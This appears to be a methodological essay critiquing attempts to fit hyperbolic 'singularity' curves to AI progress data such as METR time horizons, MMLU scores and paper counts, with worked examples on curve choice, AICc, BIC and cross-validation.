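Pedersen collected five series, fitted them all and kept the one with a peak. If all the underlying trends were straight and only random errors bent the data, each series would bend upward about half the time. Copilot's share has too few points to show a bend, which leaves four series, and the chance that at least one of them bends upward is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94 percent. The chance of getting a date is somewhat lower, because a very slight bend puts the peak beyond the end of the search range.

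The bend in the paper count is probably real, and Pedersen describes its peak as unambiguous. But the rule would usually find a singularity in four noisy straight lines, so it needs to be stricter. It could count a series only if the best hyperbola fits significantly better than the straight line, with a threshold that becomes stricter as the number of series grows. Pedersen suggests adding other benchmarks, purchases of computing power and salaries. Without a stricter rule, these would mostly add chances of an accidental peak.

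The series for Copilot's share of code has two data points, probably from GitHub (2023), which reported that Copilot generated an average of 27 percent of users' code at its launch in June 2022 and 46 percent in February 2023. A hyperbola with an offset can pass exactly through any two points wherever its pole is, so the series has an RSS of zero at every trial date. Pedersen acknowledges this and keeps the series "along for the ride". A share cannot exceed 100 percent, but a straight line through these two points reaches that limit around the end of 2024, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a share with any unbounded curve.

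### What the paper count measures

The date now depends on the number of papers that mention emergence. Pedersen used trailing 12-month totals, so neighbouring points overlap, and the post's 95 percent confidence interval, which comes from the profile, is too narrow unless the calculation accounts for this. Dating each total by the end of its window would also move the pole about six months later, or 16 billion milliseconds on the countdown.

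Research on language models was also growing much faster than arXiv as a whole. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of these models, found that language models were the subject of over 30 percent of the arXiv papers in its sample by late 2024. At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, the share was 75 percent. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 5 ACL papers on "large language models" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. If a fixed fraction of such papers mention emergence, this growth alone will raise the count of "emergent" papers. The growth also has to slow eventually, because a topic with 75 percent of a conference's papers can increase its share by only a third.

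Another problem is that researchers use "emergent" in different senses. In June 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Their paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), so the term spread quickly. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other researchers call an ability, such as legal reasoning, emergent simply because no one explicitly trained the model for it. A keyword count combines these meanings and also includes papers by sceptics. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described 2023 work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which 25 of 29 performance metrics showed no emergence. Papers like that raise the count as much as discoveries do, so Pedersen is too generous in describing the series as the rate at which people discover emergent behaviour.

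Some of the rise could come from AI writing tools. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the use of just over a thousand words has shifted since these tools appeared, most strongly in computer science. If "emergent" is one of those words, part of the curve reflects a change in how papers are written.

### The corrected scores

On 11 February 2026 Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores after a reader, Connor Shepherd, pointed out that they were wrong.

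| Model | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| o1 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 89.6% | 90.8% |

The date stayed the same to the millisecond. Pedersen attributes this to MMLU having no influence and does not present it as a sign that the forecast is robust. All three scores could have been zero without changing the date, as long as the series still had no peak.

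The correction to Claude's score is also open to question, because the score depends on the prompting method. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives 88.7 percent with five worked examples in the prompt, 88.3 percent with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, and 90.4 percent with both. Pedersen had copied the 88.7 percent from GPT-4o's row, but it is also an official result for Claude. For GPT-4o, Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* reports 88.7 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 87.2 percent without. Adding worked examples or step-by-step reasoning raises these scores by 1.5 to 2.1 points, which is more than any of the three corrections, so a series for curve fitting should use one prompting method throughout.

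### Attention and capability

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention to them accelerates. On this reading, t0 is the date when people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about AI. As support, Pedersen cites signs of social strain, including delayed regulation, falling trust and 1.1 million layoffs announced in the United States in 2025. Employers explicitly blamed AI for just over 55,000 of those layoffs, or about 5 percent. None of this evidence was used in the fit, so it can't support a date in 2034.

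Pedersen also rightly warns that the trend may bend into a logistic curve, that five series are too few, and that the meaning of the date depends on whether excitement leads or follows progress. A weaker form of the claim about attention is still plausible, since researchers clearly publish far more about AI than they used to. Showing that their attention is heading for a pole would require at least measuring AI papers as a share of all papers and comparing the fit with that of an exponential.

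The claim about machines has weaker support. Four series supposedly show steady improvement, but Copilot's has only two points, which could lie on almost any curve. Release gaps depend on companies' schedules and don't measure how much better each model is. Tokens per dollar is a price, and a straight line on its logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Pedersen also notes that this series falls as well as rises, because some newer models cost more than older ones. Such scatter makes a bend in either direction hard to detect.

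That leaves MMLU, the only direct measure of ability among the five. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes that leading models now routinely score above 90 percent, so the test no longer separates them. If a model's error rate halved every year, its score might rise from 80 percent to 90, 95 and then 97.5. Each gain would be half the size of the last, even though the error rate fell by the same proportion each year.

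A scale can also create acceleration. According to Schaeffer, some apparent emergence comes from metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. For example, a model that has to produce a five-digit number might get each digit right 50 percent of the time in year 0 and improve by 10 percentage points a year. If errors in different digits are independent, it gets the whole number right 3 percent of the time in year 0, 17 percent in year 2 and 59 percent in year 4. Applying Pedersen's rule gives a singularity at year 5.9, eleven months after the model has reached 100 percent.

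Broader measures do not support a constant rate either. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four capability metrics. In its September update, it estimated that the best scores on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by 6 points a year among the models before them.

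## How the fitted date changes with the curve

Pedersen gave every curve an offset and an exponent of 1. Both choices affect the date, and a little calculus shows by how much.

### Two rules for the date

Without an offset, the hyperbola is y = A/(t0 − t)^q and its slope is

y′ = qA/(t0 − t)^(q+1)

Dividing the slope by y gives the growth rate, g = q/(t0 − t). Rearranging this gives the growth-rate rule:

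t0 − t = q/g

An offset spoils this rule, because y then includes an unknown constant and the growth rate of the hyperbolic part is unknown too. But the slope does not contain c, and neither does the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes:

y″ = q(q + 1)A/(t0 − t)^(q+2)

Dividing the slope by the curvature removes A and gives the curvature rule:

t0 − t = (q + 1) · y′/y″

For the curves in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, where q is 1, the time left is twice the slope divided by the curvature.

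The curve 10/(10 − t) can serve as a check. At year 4 the pole is six years away, and the curve's level is 1.667, its slope is 0.278 and its curvature is 0.0926. Someone who knew these last three numbers exactly, but not q, would get the following answers.

| Assumed q | Years to the pole, no offset | Years to the pole, with an offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
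| 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 |

With an offset, all five curves can have exactly the right level, slope and curvature at year 4. They differ only in how fast the curvature is changing, which cannot be measured reliably from a short, noisy series.

An analyst who is sure that there is no offset can estimate t0 without assuming a value for q. In that case, the growth rate g has derivative g′ = q/(t0 − t)², so t0 − t = g/g′. The estimate still depends on curvature, because g′ is the curvature of log y.

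### How well anyone can know the curvature

Growth rates are fairly easy to measure. If q is fixed and there is no offset, the variations in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would change the time left before the pole by less than 10 percent, whereas changing q from 1 to 2 doubles that time.

Curvature is much harder to estimate than the growth rate. Suppose 16 time horizons are spread evenly over three years and each differs from the trend by about 35 percent. A quadratic fitted to their logarithms gives a growth rate of 1.9 a year in the middle of the series, rising by 0.5 a year. The 95 percent margin of error is about 8 percent for the growth rate but about 80 percent for its yearly rise, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

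| Yearly rise in the growth rate | Pole, measured from the middle of the series | Pole, measured from the last observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.1 | 19 years | 17.5 years |

These dates are rough because the logarithm of a hyperbola is not exactly a quadratic, but more exact arithmetic would not make the forecast reliable. Doubling the number of models over the same three years would cut the margin of error on the curvature by only about 30 percent. Spreading the same 16 models over six years would cut it by three quarters, although the mechanism behind the growth may have changed by then.

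### Five dates from one series

In August 2025, soon after METR published its time horizon for GPT-5, LessWrong user Valentin2026 fitted hyperbolas without an offset to METR's series. The idea came from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities diverge as a power of the distance from a critical point. Valentin2026 reported a divergence date for each q from 1 to 5. The table also shows when each curve reaches a 40-hour time horizon, calculated from Valentin2026's results assuming a working month of 167 hours.

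| q | Divergence date | Days after the previous date | Curve reaches 40 hours | Time from a one-month task to the pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | – | Start of November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 181 | Early March 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 193 | Late May 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 195 | Mid-July 2026 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 196 | Mid-August 2026 | 362 days |

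The growth-rate rule explains the spacing of the fitted dates. If all five curves had the same growth rate g on the same day, each extra unit of q would add 1/g to the date. An exponential fitted to the same data grows at 1.84 a year, which would make each step 1/1.84 of a year, or 198 days. The actual steps are shorter than this but get closer to it as q increases.

The gaps between the fitted dates are slightly smaller than they would be if all the curves reached the same growth rate on the same day. The curve with q = 1 reaches a growth rate of 1.84 around 22 April 2025, and the curve with q = 5 reaches it about four weeks earlier. If s is the time since the day when the growth rate was g, the hyperbola is proportional to (1 − gs/q)^(−q), which approaches the exponential e^(gs) as q rises.

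Valentin2026 found that the error kept falling until q = 40, which by the growth-rate rule puts the pole around the end of 2046. The paper ruled out such large values because exponents in physical systems are usually close to 1, and because the pole should come no more than a few months after AI can handle month-long tasks. By these criteria, q = 3 was already barely plausible.

The argument about month-long tasks cited Nikola Jurkovic of METR as suggesting that a model with 80 percent success on such tasks could do any cognitive work a human can. Jurkovic replied that the intended claim was different, namely that a naive extrapolation puts the 80 percent horizon at a month or more by the end of the decade. So the date moved from the 2040s to 2026 because of an analogy with physics and a misreading, not because of how well the curves fit.

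### What happened on the first three dates

Three of the five dates have passed, including 15 November 2026, which Valentin2026 noted was almost exactly von Foerster's doomsday. METR measured finite horizons after each of those three dates. The table compares the curves with two AI models, released in late November 2025 and early February 2026.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
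| Hyperbola, q = 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 hours | 21 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.0 hours | 10 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 5 | 4.5 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Exponential | 3.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| METR's estimate | 4.8 hours | 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It rules out the curve with q = 1, which had already diverged, but it can't separate the others because METR's interval for this model extended beyond 20 hours.

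METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 cannot show which q fits best, because its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes every finite value in the column. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The task sets also differ. Valentin2026 fitted the original set, but METR measured Opus 4.6 on version 1.1, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Unadjusted, the 12 hours favour a hyperbola with a q between 2 and 3. Removing a rise of that size leaves about 8 hours, which is closer to q = 5.

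Two days after the second date, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. So around the time the curve with q = 2 was supposed to become infinite, the task set could barely distinguish 20 hours from 100. The result is still evidence against that curve, which would have required the model to succeed on nearly every task METR had.

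The update from Kinniment and colleagues came five days after the third date and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The curve with q = 3 had passed that level in late May and a working month in late July, so it was much too high by November. The exponential was too low, because it does not reach a 40-hour working week until the end of February 2027.

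This comparison is loose because most of the new task lengths are estimates and the new tasks differ from those Valentin2026 used. The measurements show that three particular curves failed, but they can't rule out a pole in time horizons. The curves for q = 4 and q = 5 are still possible, though somewhat high.

An analyst who still favors the hyperbola can also refit it. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which makes 1/g about 158 days. Counting from METR's update, the growth-rate rule now puts the pole in late April 2027 for q = 1 and in March 2028 for q = 3, sixteen months later than before. If growth is exponential, g is constant, so the date moves one day later each day for anyone who keeps applying the rule with a fixed q.

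### An unfair comparison

In the original post, Valentin2026 also said that the hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential did. Another LessWrong user, gjm, read the code and found that the two fits were not comparable. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in hours, but fitted the exponential as a straight line through their logarithms. It then compared the squared errors in hours, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

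| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Raw values | 0.209 |
| Exponential | Logarithms | 1.29 |
| Exponential, refitted by gjm | Raw values | 0.107 |

Refitting cut the exponential's error by a factor of 12 and reversed the result. The exponential's error is now lower than the hyperbola's, which gjm had put at 0.141 in an earlier comment. When gjm fitted the hyperbola to logarithms instead, its total error was about 6.9, much higher than either exponential's. That total also seems to be in raw hours, so it is not quite the right score for a fit to logarithms, but the gap is large.

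Four made-up points can reproduce the whole mistake. Their values are 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 at years 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the last three double every year and the first is half what that trend implies. The hyperbola has q = 1 and no offset, and the last column uses base-2 logarithms.

| Curve | Fitted to | Squared error, raw values | Squared error, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Logarithms | 1.73 | 0.30 |
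| Hyperbola | Raw values | 1.53 | 2.6 |
| Exponential | Raw values | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Hyperbola | Logarithms | 3.9 | 1.77 |

Fitting the exponential to logarithms pulls it toward the low first point, because a miss of only half a unit there is a large proportional error. The curve then overshoots the last point by 1.2 units and fits the raw values slightly worse than the hyperbola does. When both curves are fitted to raw values, or both to logarithms, the exponential fits much better. The hyperbola's pole also moves, from 0.69 years after the last point in the raw fit to 0.38 years after it in the logarithmic fit.

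A fit to raw horizons mostly follows the newest models, though neither scale is wrong in itself. The refitted exponential grows at a rate of 1.84 a year, which means it doubles every 137 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, so the raw fit is close to the 2025 figure. At 210 days per doubling, each unit of q would add 303 days to the date instead of 198. The sigmoid in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) is also fitted to raw horizons, so the same caution applies.

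Valentin2026 checked the code, told gjm "you are completely right" and put a correction at the top of the post. In it, Valentin2026 keeps the motivation for trying a hyperbola but says there is no experimental confirmation so far. The correction was possible only because Valentin2026 had published the data and code, for which gjm gave full credit.

METR made a similar comparison in its original paper, using AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and also found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. These results are evidence against hyperbolas with a small q, but they provide little evidence about a hyperbola with a q of 20 or 40, because it is nearly exponential over a few years.

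### Good fits that disagree about the future

After correcting the comparison, gjm tried two more curves on the same data. One was a double exponential,

H = exp(exp(b(t − t0)) − c)

where t0 only shifts the curve in time and is not a pole. It was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye and had a very similar total error, but it predicts much faster growth. The other was an S-shaped curve,

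H = a + b·tanh(c(t − t0))

where tanh is a function that climbs from −1 to 1, so that H can never exceed a + b. It looked equally good and had a lower total error, which is unsurprising with four constants, and it predicts much slower growth. gjm recommended the exponential for short-term extrapolation and extreme caution beyond that.

Readers can easily underestimate how much the curves disagree. All three curves in the next table equal 1 today and are growing at 1.84 a year. The double exponential's growth rate rises by a fifth every year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 20.

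| Curve | A year ago | Today | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.15 | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| Exponential | 0.16 | 1 | 40 | 9,900 |
| Double exponential | 0.19 | 1 | 85 | 3.3 million |

A year ago, the highest and lowest curves were less than 0.04 apart, a gap too small to see on a chart of raw values. On a logarithmic chart the gap is about 20 percent, which is still well within the scatter of time horizons. None of the three curves has a pole, so adding a hyperbola would widen the range of forecasts further without explaining the past any better.

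### A hyperbola in the logarithm

When Epoch AI tested for acceleration in April 2026, one of its candidate curves was a + b/(t0 − t), the same formula as Pedersen's. But Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and that makes it a very different model. The horizon itself then follows

y = e^(a + b/(t0 − t))

The table compares the hyperbola y = 32/(t0 − t) with a curve whose base-2 logarithm is a hyperbola, 32/(t0 − t) − 1. The two curves have the same pole, start at 1, and double in the first 16 years.

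| Years left to t0 | Hyperbola in y | Hyperbola in the logarithm of y |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 |
| 2 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 1 | 32 | 2.1 billion |

The ordinary hyperbola doubles each time the number of years left before the pole t0 halves. The other curve goes from y to 2y², so its number of digits roughly doubles. It eventually exceeds any curve of the form A/(t0 − t)^q with the same pole, however large q is.

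Fitting the logarithm of the horizon usually gives a later date than fitting the raw horizon to the same recent data, as the curvature rule shows. For example, if a horizon is growing at 1.9 a year and its growth rate is rising by 0.5 a year, the logarithm has a slope of 1.9 and a curvature of 0.5, so with q = 1 the pole is 2 × 1.9/0.5 = 7.6 years away. The raw horizon, measured in multiples of its present value, also has a slope of 1.9, but its curvature is 1.9² + 0.5 = 4.11, so the pole is 2 × 1.9/4.11 = 0.92 years away, or about eleven months.

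The difference comes from the 1.9², the curvature that any exponential has on a raw scale, so Pedersen's rule would give a pole for exponential growth on a raw scale but not on a logarithmic one. Even if the growth rate stopped rising, the pole in the raw fit would be 2/1.9 years away, or just over a year.

The change of scale also affects the other candidate curves. An exponential fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, which Epoch AI also tried, is a double exponential in hours. A hyperbola fitted to the ECI behaves like one fitted to that logarithm, because the index gains a roughly fixed number of points each time the horizon doubles.

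Even the logarithm may be the wrong scale for judging curvature. If a series begins in the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, its early growth rate looks too high. This hides part of any later acceleration and delays the fitted date.

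## Comparing curves on the data used to fit them

Many people choose between curves fitted to the same series by picking the one with the highest R². If all the errors are measured on the same scale, this is always the curve with the lowest RSS. This method works when the curves have the same number of constants, but otherwise it favours curves with more constants.

The parabola a + bt + dt² becomes a straight line when d is zero, so its best fit is never worse than the line's. It is nearly always slightly better, because some small value of d will match the random errors. Similarly, a hyperbola with a free exponent can approximate an exponential very closely when q is large. If 12 points scatter at random around a straight line, adding an unneeded third constant reduces the RSS by 10 percent on average.

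R² also makes large differences in fit look small. When R² rises from 0.980 to 0.985, the unexplained share of the variation falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, so the RSS falls by a quarter.

### Charging for extra constants

A fitted model usually predicts new data less accurately than the data used to fit it, even when its equation is the right one, as Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, explain. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this with a penalty for each constant. For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors,

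AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2K

where n is the number of observations. K is the number of constants plus one, because the fit also estimates the size of the errors. Lower scores are better. The penalty is too small for short series, so a corrected version, AICc, increases it:

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

*Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004) recommends AICc unless the number of data points is more than about 40 times K, the number of estimated parameters in the largest model. If that model is a curve with three constants, K is 4 because the error variance also counts, so the threshold is about 160 points.

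Suppose an exponential with two constants (K = 3) and a hyperbola with three (K = 4) are fitted to the same 12 points. Their AICc penalties are 6 + 24/8 = 9 and 8 + 40/7 = 13.7, a difference of 4.7. The hyperbola therefore has the lower AICc only if its RSS is less than e^(−4.7/12), or 0.675, times the exponential's, which is a reduction of about a third. If the hyperbola also has an offset, its RSS must be 60 percent lower than the exponential's.

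The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty 2K with K·ln(n). The table shows how much a third constant has to reduce the RSS under each criterion.

| Observations | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 69% | 23% |
| 12 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 4% | 5% | 8% |

When 12 points scatter around a straight line, adding an unnecessary third constant lowers the AICc by chance about 7 percent of the time, the BIC about 18 percent, and the AIC about 23 percent.

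AICc and BIC can rank the curves differently. If the exponential has an RSS of 0.90 and the hyperbola has an RSS of 0.66, which is 27 percent lower, the exponential has the better AICc by 1.0 but the hyperbola has the better BIC by 1.2. Neither difference means much. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a model within 2 points of the best AICc score still has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none.

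Some analysts convert the differences into Akaike weights, which add up to 1. Each model's weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its score and the best score. With two models, a difference of 1.0 gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

### Leaving out one point at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each observation in turn, refits the curve to the rest and checks how well the new fit predicts the removed value. Suppose time horizons are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 hours in successive years, so their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. A straight line through the logarithms corresponds to an exponential curve for the horizons themselves, and a parabola corresponds to the log-quadratic curve, which is superexponential but has no pole.

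| Year left out | True value | Line's prediction | Parabola's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.57 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When both curves are fitted to all five points, the parabola's RSS is 71 percent lower than the line's, at 0.11 compared with 0.40. But the parabola's squared leave-one-out errors add up to 1.81, compared with 1.64 for the line. AICc is undefined for the parabola because n − K − 1 is zero.

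Only the last row is a forecast, and both curves miss it by a full doubling. Rows 1 to 3 are a much easier problem because each curve has data on both sides of the gap.

The usual leave-one-out score adds up the log probability densities that the refitted models assign to the values left out. It estimates the expected log predictive density, and higher is better. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, treats a difference below 4 as small and advises comparing a larger one with its standard error. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, report that this standard error is often too small. They found the method least reliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model can explain, and when there are fewer than about 100 observations. A typical comparison of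 AI growth curves has at least two of these problems.

| Score | What it estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AICc | Accuracy on a repeat of the same measurements at the same dates | Independent, normal errors of constant size, and data that determine every constant |
| BIC | How probable the data are under each form, averaged over possible values of its constants | Independent errors, a fixed list of candidates, and enough data for the approximation to work |
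| Leave-one-out | Accuracy on one missing observation | A missing value that is independent of the others once the curve is known |

None of these scores measures how well a curve predicts later years. To measure that, Sivula and colleagues recommend leaving out future data. Gelman and colleagues set BIC aside in their review because it was not designed to estimate predictive accuracy.

Counting constants can also be inexact, because a constant restricted to a certain range may count as less than one. Gelman and colleagues give the example of an average that has to be positive. If the data are far above zero, the restriction has no effect and the average counts as one constant. If the data are close to zero, the average counts as roughly half, because the restriction supplies much of the information about it. A divergence date has to be later than the last observation, so it may also count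 as less than one constant, but AICc always counts it as one.

### Correlated errors and missing outliers

All three scores can overstate the evidence when neighbouring errors are similar. As an extreme case, suppose an analyst lists each of 12 observations twice. The copies add no information, but they raise n to 24. If the hyperbola's RSS is 25 percent lower than the exponential's, its AICc is 1.3 points worse on the original data but 4.0 points better on the doubled data.

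Overlapping 12-month totals come close to this. METR's horizons have a subtler version of the problem. The models attempt the same tasks, so an error in one task's length affects many horizons at once.

Colorado State University's *AIC, AICc, QAIC, and AICc* uses an effective sample size instead of the raw count in the AICc correction. This helps with the penalty, but the n in front of the logarithm also needs adjusting, and modelling the correlation directly is better still. For cross-validation, an analyst can leave out a block of neighbouring observations along with the one being predicted. With 12-month totals, the block has to include the 11 totals on each side, because they share months with the one being predicted.

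Removing outliers after seeing the fit can also change which curve AICc favours, even when both curves miss the outlier equally. In the earlier example, the exponential had an RSS of 0.90, the hyperbola had 0.66, and AICc favoured the exponential by 1.0. Suppose both curves miss one early point by 0.6, which contributes 0.36 to each total. Deleting it leaves 0.54 and 0.30, even before refitting, and AICc now favours the hyperbola by 1.2. The difference in RSS is still 0.24, but it counts for more because the remaining noise looks smaller.

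If a point is excluded, every candidate curve has to be refitted to the remaining data, because scores from different sets of observations are not comparable. A good reason for excluding a point, such as a faulty measurement, should apply whatever the curve looks like. The safest course is to report the comparison with and without the point, or to use an error model that allows for occasional large misses.

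### A horizon measured against people

METR's 50 percent horizon holds AI models to the same success rate however long the task is. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR timed. The author writes the success curves as

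log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(task length in minutes)

where a describes performance on one-minute tasks and b, the slope, describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The human and AI curves cross at

length = 2^[(a_AI − a_human)/(b_AI − b_human)]

METR's human data give a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, and GPT-5 has a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. The exponent is 1.55/0.19, or 8.2, so the curves cross at about 286 minutes. The unrounded figures give 269 minutes. GPT-5 is more reliable than these people on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

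If the AI slope falls to the human slope, the denominator reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. At that point the AI's success falls no faster than people's, which can happen without unlimited ability. The pole therefore has a clear meaning, which is unusual for a measure of AI progress.

The author compared a two-constant exponential with a three-constant hyperbola, A/(t0 − t)^m, using AICc.

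| Measure | Weight of exponential | Weight of hyperbola | Difference in AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 percent horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Human-relative horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 | about 9 |

The differences in the last column follow from the weights. The author concludes that METR's own measure is probably exponential and the human-relative one hyperbolic. But the first result is effectively a tie. In a series of 12 points, a difference of 0.4 would mean that the hyperbola had an RSS 30 percent lower than the exponential's and scored worse only because of the penalty for its extra constant.

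The second result looks strong, but the comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3. There are real reasons to exclude them. GPT-2 could not use the same software tools as later models, many of its scores were filled in as zero, and METR tested a substitute for GPT-3, which was no longer available. But the comparison keeps GPT-3.5, for which METR also used a substitute, and the post mentions that the excluded points looked like outliers on the chart. It also warns that the weights are quite sensitive to such choices and suggests that cross-validation might be better.

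The hyperbola also gives dates for when AI will exceed human reliability at every task length. These dates depend on how well people do on the longest tasks. METR regards its human results as weak because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, so the analysis also uses stronger assumptions about human performance.

| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected catch-up |
|---|---|
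| 22% (METR's data) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | 16 April 2027 |

METR then published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. The human-relative horizon jumped from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or 7.4 billion hours. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40, against 0.38 for people, in the author's rounded figures. When the gap is this small, a tiny error in either slope greatly changes the horizon. The next table varies only the gap in slopes and holds the difference in *a* at about 0.77, which reproduces the reported figure.

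| Gap between the slopes | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 × 10²¹ hours |
| 0.02 | 7.4 billion hours |
| 0.03 | about a million hours |
| 0.06 | about 130 hours |

For GPT-5, an error of 0.01 in the gap changes the horizon by about a third. AICc assumes errors of constant size, even on a logarithmic scale, but this measure's errors grow without limit as it approaches its pole.

If we assume that people complete half of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the ranking of the two models reverses. The author warns against reading much into the 444 billion figure and calls for better human data, but expects the new result to strengthen the case for a hyperbola. That result would support the fitted curve only weakly, because the curve's pole is nine months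 later and the curve could not have risen a billionfold between two models released in the same month.

A model can also approach the human slope by becoming less reliable on short tasks. A hypothetical model with GPT-5's 50 percent horizon but with a = 2.97 and b = 0.42 would fail 4.9 percent of one-minute tasks, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-5. Its predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks would be 23 percent instead of 16 percent, and its human-relative horizon would be 2^14 minutes (273 hours), which is 57 times GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.5 had a flatter slope and a slightly lower a than the models before it.

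The argument for a hyperbola depends on AI slopes moving steadily towards the human one. That trend is noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even among OpenAI's models alone, and if extended directly, AI slopes would reach the human one around 2029 rather than 2026. If the gap shrank at a steady rate, the crossing formula would make the *logarithm* of the horizon hyperbolic, a far more explosive curve than the one fitted. The post mentions a curve derived from that formula as an alternative.

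The slopes may have no real trend. Alexander Barry's METR note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), tested several success curves on task families left out of the fit. Giving every AI model the same slope produced the best predictions, which suggests that the separate slopes add more noise than information. With a common slope steeper than the human one, the denominator is constant, so steady gains in *a* produce exponential growth and there is no pole.

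The calculation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made all its fitted slopes slightly too shallow. The correction could greatly change a measure that divides by a gap of 0.02, depending on how much the human slope changes too.

### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) starts from the individual task results instead of a finished list of horizons. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, with AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. The chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, and on how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.

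A task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but tasks of the same length also vary greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Moss then tried four trends for ability over time, allowing each AI model to fall above or below the trend. A linear trend means exponential growth in time horizons, and a quadratic one means steadily shortening doubling times. The power-law trend can curve upward or downward, and the saturating trend levels off. The table gives the average estimated dates at which each trend reaches 50 percent horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95 percent intervals for the 125-year dates.

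| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years | 95 percent interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

All four curves fit about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores are within about 6 points of each other, and their Brier scores, which average the squared differences between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, are all about 0.067. A 6-point difference is above Vehtari's threshold of 4, so it has to be judged against the standard errors. Moss treats the trends as indistinguishable.

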